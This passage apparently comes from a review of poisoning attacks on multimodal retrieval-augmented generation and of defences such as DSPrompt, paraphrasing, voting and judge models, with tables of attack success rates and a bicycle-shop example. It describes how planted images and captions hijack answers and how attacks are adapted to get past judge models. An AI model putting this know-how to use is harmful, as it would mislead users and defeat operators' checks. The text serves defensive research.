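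Here F(q) and F(d) are the embeddings of the query and the whole planted entry, and f(x) and g(t) are those of the entry's image and text. The first term keeps the entry close to the query, and the second makes its own text the best match for its image. PoisonedEye proposed this version, and Liu and colleagues used it with β = 0.4 in the first two rows of the table below, which shows how often a planted entry ranked first.

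| What the attack targets | Dataset | No defence | RoCLIP | DSPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A class of photos | Places365 | 82.3% | 25.8% | 6.7% |
| A class of photos | ImageNet | 71.4% | 57.6% | 4.4% |
| Every question | WebQA | 73.0% | 67.0% | 0.3% |
| One question at a time | InfoSeek | 100.0% | 83.0% | 18.0% |

Liu and colleagues describe all four DSPrompt rates as single-digit, but the last is 18%. That figure appears to rest on only 50 questions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 31%. The defence also made ordinary search worse on WebQA. Measured with the original encoder, the top three results were only 69.5% as similar to the question as the top three without the defence.

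The planted entries in these tests came from the original attacks, which did not target the finished soft prompts. An attacker who has the prompts could run PGD through them, and the published results don't show how well that would work. Training against a changing attacker is good preparation for this attack, but the finished prompts still need to be tested against it.

The soft prompts may also have learned to recognise the attacker's wording. Many training entries, and the test entries in the first two rows, contained an answer such as "Sorry, I don't know". The retriever adds an entry's image and text embeddings together, so demoting that phrase would lower an entry's rank even if the altered pixels still worked. Testing the same images with ordinary captions would separate the two effects.

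DSPrompt needs no extra step after the search, but it raised the average time per question from 3.6 to 6.7 seconds. RoCLIP took 11.1 seconds.

### Rewording the question

An operator can have a language model paraphrase each question before the search, because an attack prepared for one wording may fail on another. Shereen and colleagues tried this against their poisoned page images. The table shows how often the poisoned page ranked first, averaged over three generators.

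| Target | Encoder | Original wording | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | CLIP | 100% | 100% |
| One question | GME | 73% | 80% |
| One question | ColPali | 53% | 20% |
| Every question | CLIP | 95% | 95% |

Paraphrasing also made ordinary search worse. With no attack, it lowered the share of questions whose top-ranked page was relevant from 67% to 61% on ColPali and from 58% to 51% on GME.

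The geometry of the embedding space explains why the defence does so little. Suppose an altered image has a cosine of 0.92 with the original question, the average for altered images at 8/255 in the ImageBind test, and the new wording has a cosine of 0.95 with the old one. These cosines correspond to angles of about 23 and 18 degrees, so the angle between the image and the new wording is at most 41 degrees and their cosine is at least 0.75. Genuine pairs in ImageBind averaged about 0.3, so the planted image would still rank first. Rewording the question does even less against an image aimed at the centre of a topic, since a paraphrase is another question in the same region.

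ColPali may be different because it compares a page with each word of the question separately. Replacing a word can remove a match that the attacker built into one patch of the page. But the 20% is one image out of five, so the drop could also be partly due to chance.

Paraphrasing the user's question does little to stop poisoned metadata, because a planted caption about a singer's earrings is still relevant to the question however it is worded. In tests by Edemacu and Shokri, with CLIP on MultimodalQA, the retriever returned the planted caption for 40.4% of the original questions and 40.9% of the paraphrased ones. Across all the retrievers and generators tested, paraphrasing lowered the attack's success rate by at most 4.5 percentage points.

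### Retrieving more entries

When a generator receives several entries, the others may contradict the planted one. In the test by Liang and colleagues mentioned earlier, giving the generator three images instead of one lowered the attack's success rate only from 70.6% to 63.1%, with drops of 3 to 11 percentage points depending on the generator. But the other two images were general photos, and many were probably irrelevant to the question. The result shows that adding images isn't enough by itself, but it gives little evidence about whether adding a second, genuine picture of the same subject would help.

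Shereen and colleagues increased the number of retrieved document pages from one to five. They measured how similar the generator's answer was to the attacker's, and a failed attack scored about 0 in this test. With CLIP as the retriever, the score for a page aimed at one question fell from 1.00 to −0.05. The attacker had optimised the page assuming the generator would see only that page, so the other four disrupted the attack.

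They then adapted the attack by adding four random pages to the generator's context during optimisation, drawn from a sample of 10% of the knowledge base. This raised the score with five retrieved pages to 0.57, and raised the score for a page aimed at every question from −0.02 to 0.54. But with GME, the original attack had scored 0.56 with one retrieved page, and even the adapted attack scored only −0.07 with five. The team rightly concludes that retrieving more pages doesn't guarantee robustness, but these results suggest that it can still help when the encoder is hard to attack. They tested only one small generator, SmolVLM.

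### Keeping the entries apart

A generator can answer from each retrieved entry separately, so that a planted entry cannot influence how it reads the others, and the system can then compare the answers. Shereen and colleagues expect majority voting to catch a single planted page easily, but they did not test it. They also warn that such methods slow the system down and can make ordinary answers worse.

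IRAG, a 2026 defence for image-text entries, isolates retrieved entries to limit the influence of poisoned text, according to Liang and colleagues. Liu and colleagues add that it checks whether images and texts match, and that it depends on several redundant references for each question.

That dependence applies to any vote. If h retrieved entries support the right answer and p planted entries support the attacker's, the right answer wins only when h is greater than p. If the system retrieves one planted entry, one genuine entry and three irrelevant ones, the vote is tied at one each. If it retrieves five planted entries and nothing else, the attacker's answer wins 5–0.

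The votes also have to come from independent sources. *Trust Before Fusion* (Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov, 2026) shows what happens when they don't. Its benchmark, QIMG-7, uses evidence chosen in advance instead of retrieving it. Each of 110 questions comes with true or falsified text, and with a true image or one of seven kinds of misleading image. The model writes three answers: one from memory, one from the text alone, and one from both the text and the image.

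Their main defence, source-aware resolution, asks a second model to rate the text and choose among the three answers. If that model rates the text as conflicting, suspicious or weak, the system uses the answer from memory. A simpler version checks only the text, without seeing the candidate answers or any information about the image. A judge model scored how well trusted evidence supported each answer, from 0 to 1. These are the results with GPT-4o mini:

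| Method | True text | Falsified text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 0.768 | 0.765 | 0.766 |
| Text and image together | 0.908 | 0.490 | 0.699 |
| Answer most similar to the other two | 0.908 | 0.481 | 0.695 |
| Text check only | 0.836 | 0.765 | 0.800 |
| Source-aware resolution | 0.881 | 0.751 | 0.816 |

Choosing the answer most similar to the others gave no protection, because two of the three answers were based on the same false text. Source-aware resolution did much better, but its advantage over the simple text check could be due to chance. With Llama 3.2, it did no better than using all the evidence.

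QIMG-7 is a weak test of defences against misleading images. When the text was true, these images changed the average score of the methods that used images by at most 2.6 points. The model that chooses the answer receives the candidate answers and details such as the image's caption and source, but not the pixels. Eletter and colleagues also report no attack designed to make false text look reliable to that model.

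Falling back on the model's memory works only if the answer is stored there. In Vis-Poison, the generators answered 78.1% of the easy questions correctly without retrieval but only 20.6% of the hard ones. For questions about a company's private documents, the figure could be close to zero, so declining to answer would be safer.

### Asking a model to judge

A judge model can check the retrieved entries and the answer before the user sees them. Shereen and colleagues asked three small vision-language models whether the retrieved page was relevant to the question, whether the answer was relevant, and whether the answer agreed with the page. They then adapted the attack by adding the judge's verdict to its loss. The table shows how often each judge accepted the page as relevant when the attack targeted a single question.

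| Judge | Ordinary attack | Prepared for other judges | Prepared for this judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 0% | 0% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| SmolVLM | 63% | 63% | 99% |

Two of the judges caught almost every ordinary attack, but each of the three accepted most of the pages designed to get past it. The other two checks failed in the same way. Pages designed for one judge did not get past the others, so an operator could require two different judges to agree, or keep the choice of judge secret. An attacker could respond by optimising for several judges at once, which the team did not test.

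The ordinary attacks were probably easy to catch. The pages started out irrelevant to every question, and the attacker's answer seems to have always been the refusal "I will not reply to you!", judging by the low scores of failed attacks in the defence tests. A plausible false answer on a relevant page would be harder to reject. The results also cover only attacks, so they don't show how many genuine answers the judges would block.

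Checking an answer against the retrieved evidence can't reveal that the evidence is false. If an edited picture shows a rooster with the wrong number of toes, an answer that repeats that number matches the picture, so a good judge should accept it.

### Three poisoned entries in one shop

Suppose a bicycle shop's assistant searches product photos and captions, and passes both to the generator. One seller alters the pixels of a watch photo so that it ranks for "red bicycle" but keeps the accurate caption. A second uploads a genuine photo of an aluminium bicycle but describes the frame as carbon in the caption. A third edits a photo of a bicycle with rim brakes to show disc brakes, and doesn't mention brakes in the caption. The table shows how each check would probably handle these entries, judging from the tests above and how the checks work.

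| Check | Altered watch photo | False caption | Edited brakes | Needs other honest evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption against image | Caught with the retriever's encoder | Missed | Missed | No |
| Forgery detection | Not tested | Missed | Usually missed | No |
| Fact-checking the caption | Missed | Caught if a reliable source gives the frame material | Missed | Yes, one outside source |
| DSPrompt | Caught unless prepared for it | Missed | Missed | No |
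| Judge of relevance | Caught unless prepared for it | Missed | Missed | No |
| Vote among separate answers | No vote for a false answer | Caught if outvoted | Caught if outvoted | Yes, more than the planted entries |

The false caption and the edited photo are relevant to questions about the bicycle, so a relevance check will not reject them. The operator can expose them only by comparing them with other evidence. If photos of the same model from two other sellers show rim brakes, a majority vote rejects the edited photo by two to one.

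If the third seller is the only one offering that model, there are no other sellers' photos to outweigh the false one. The shop could then take the brake type from the manufacturer's specifications, if it has them. Otherwise, the assistant can tell the customer that its answer comes from a single seller's photo.
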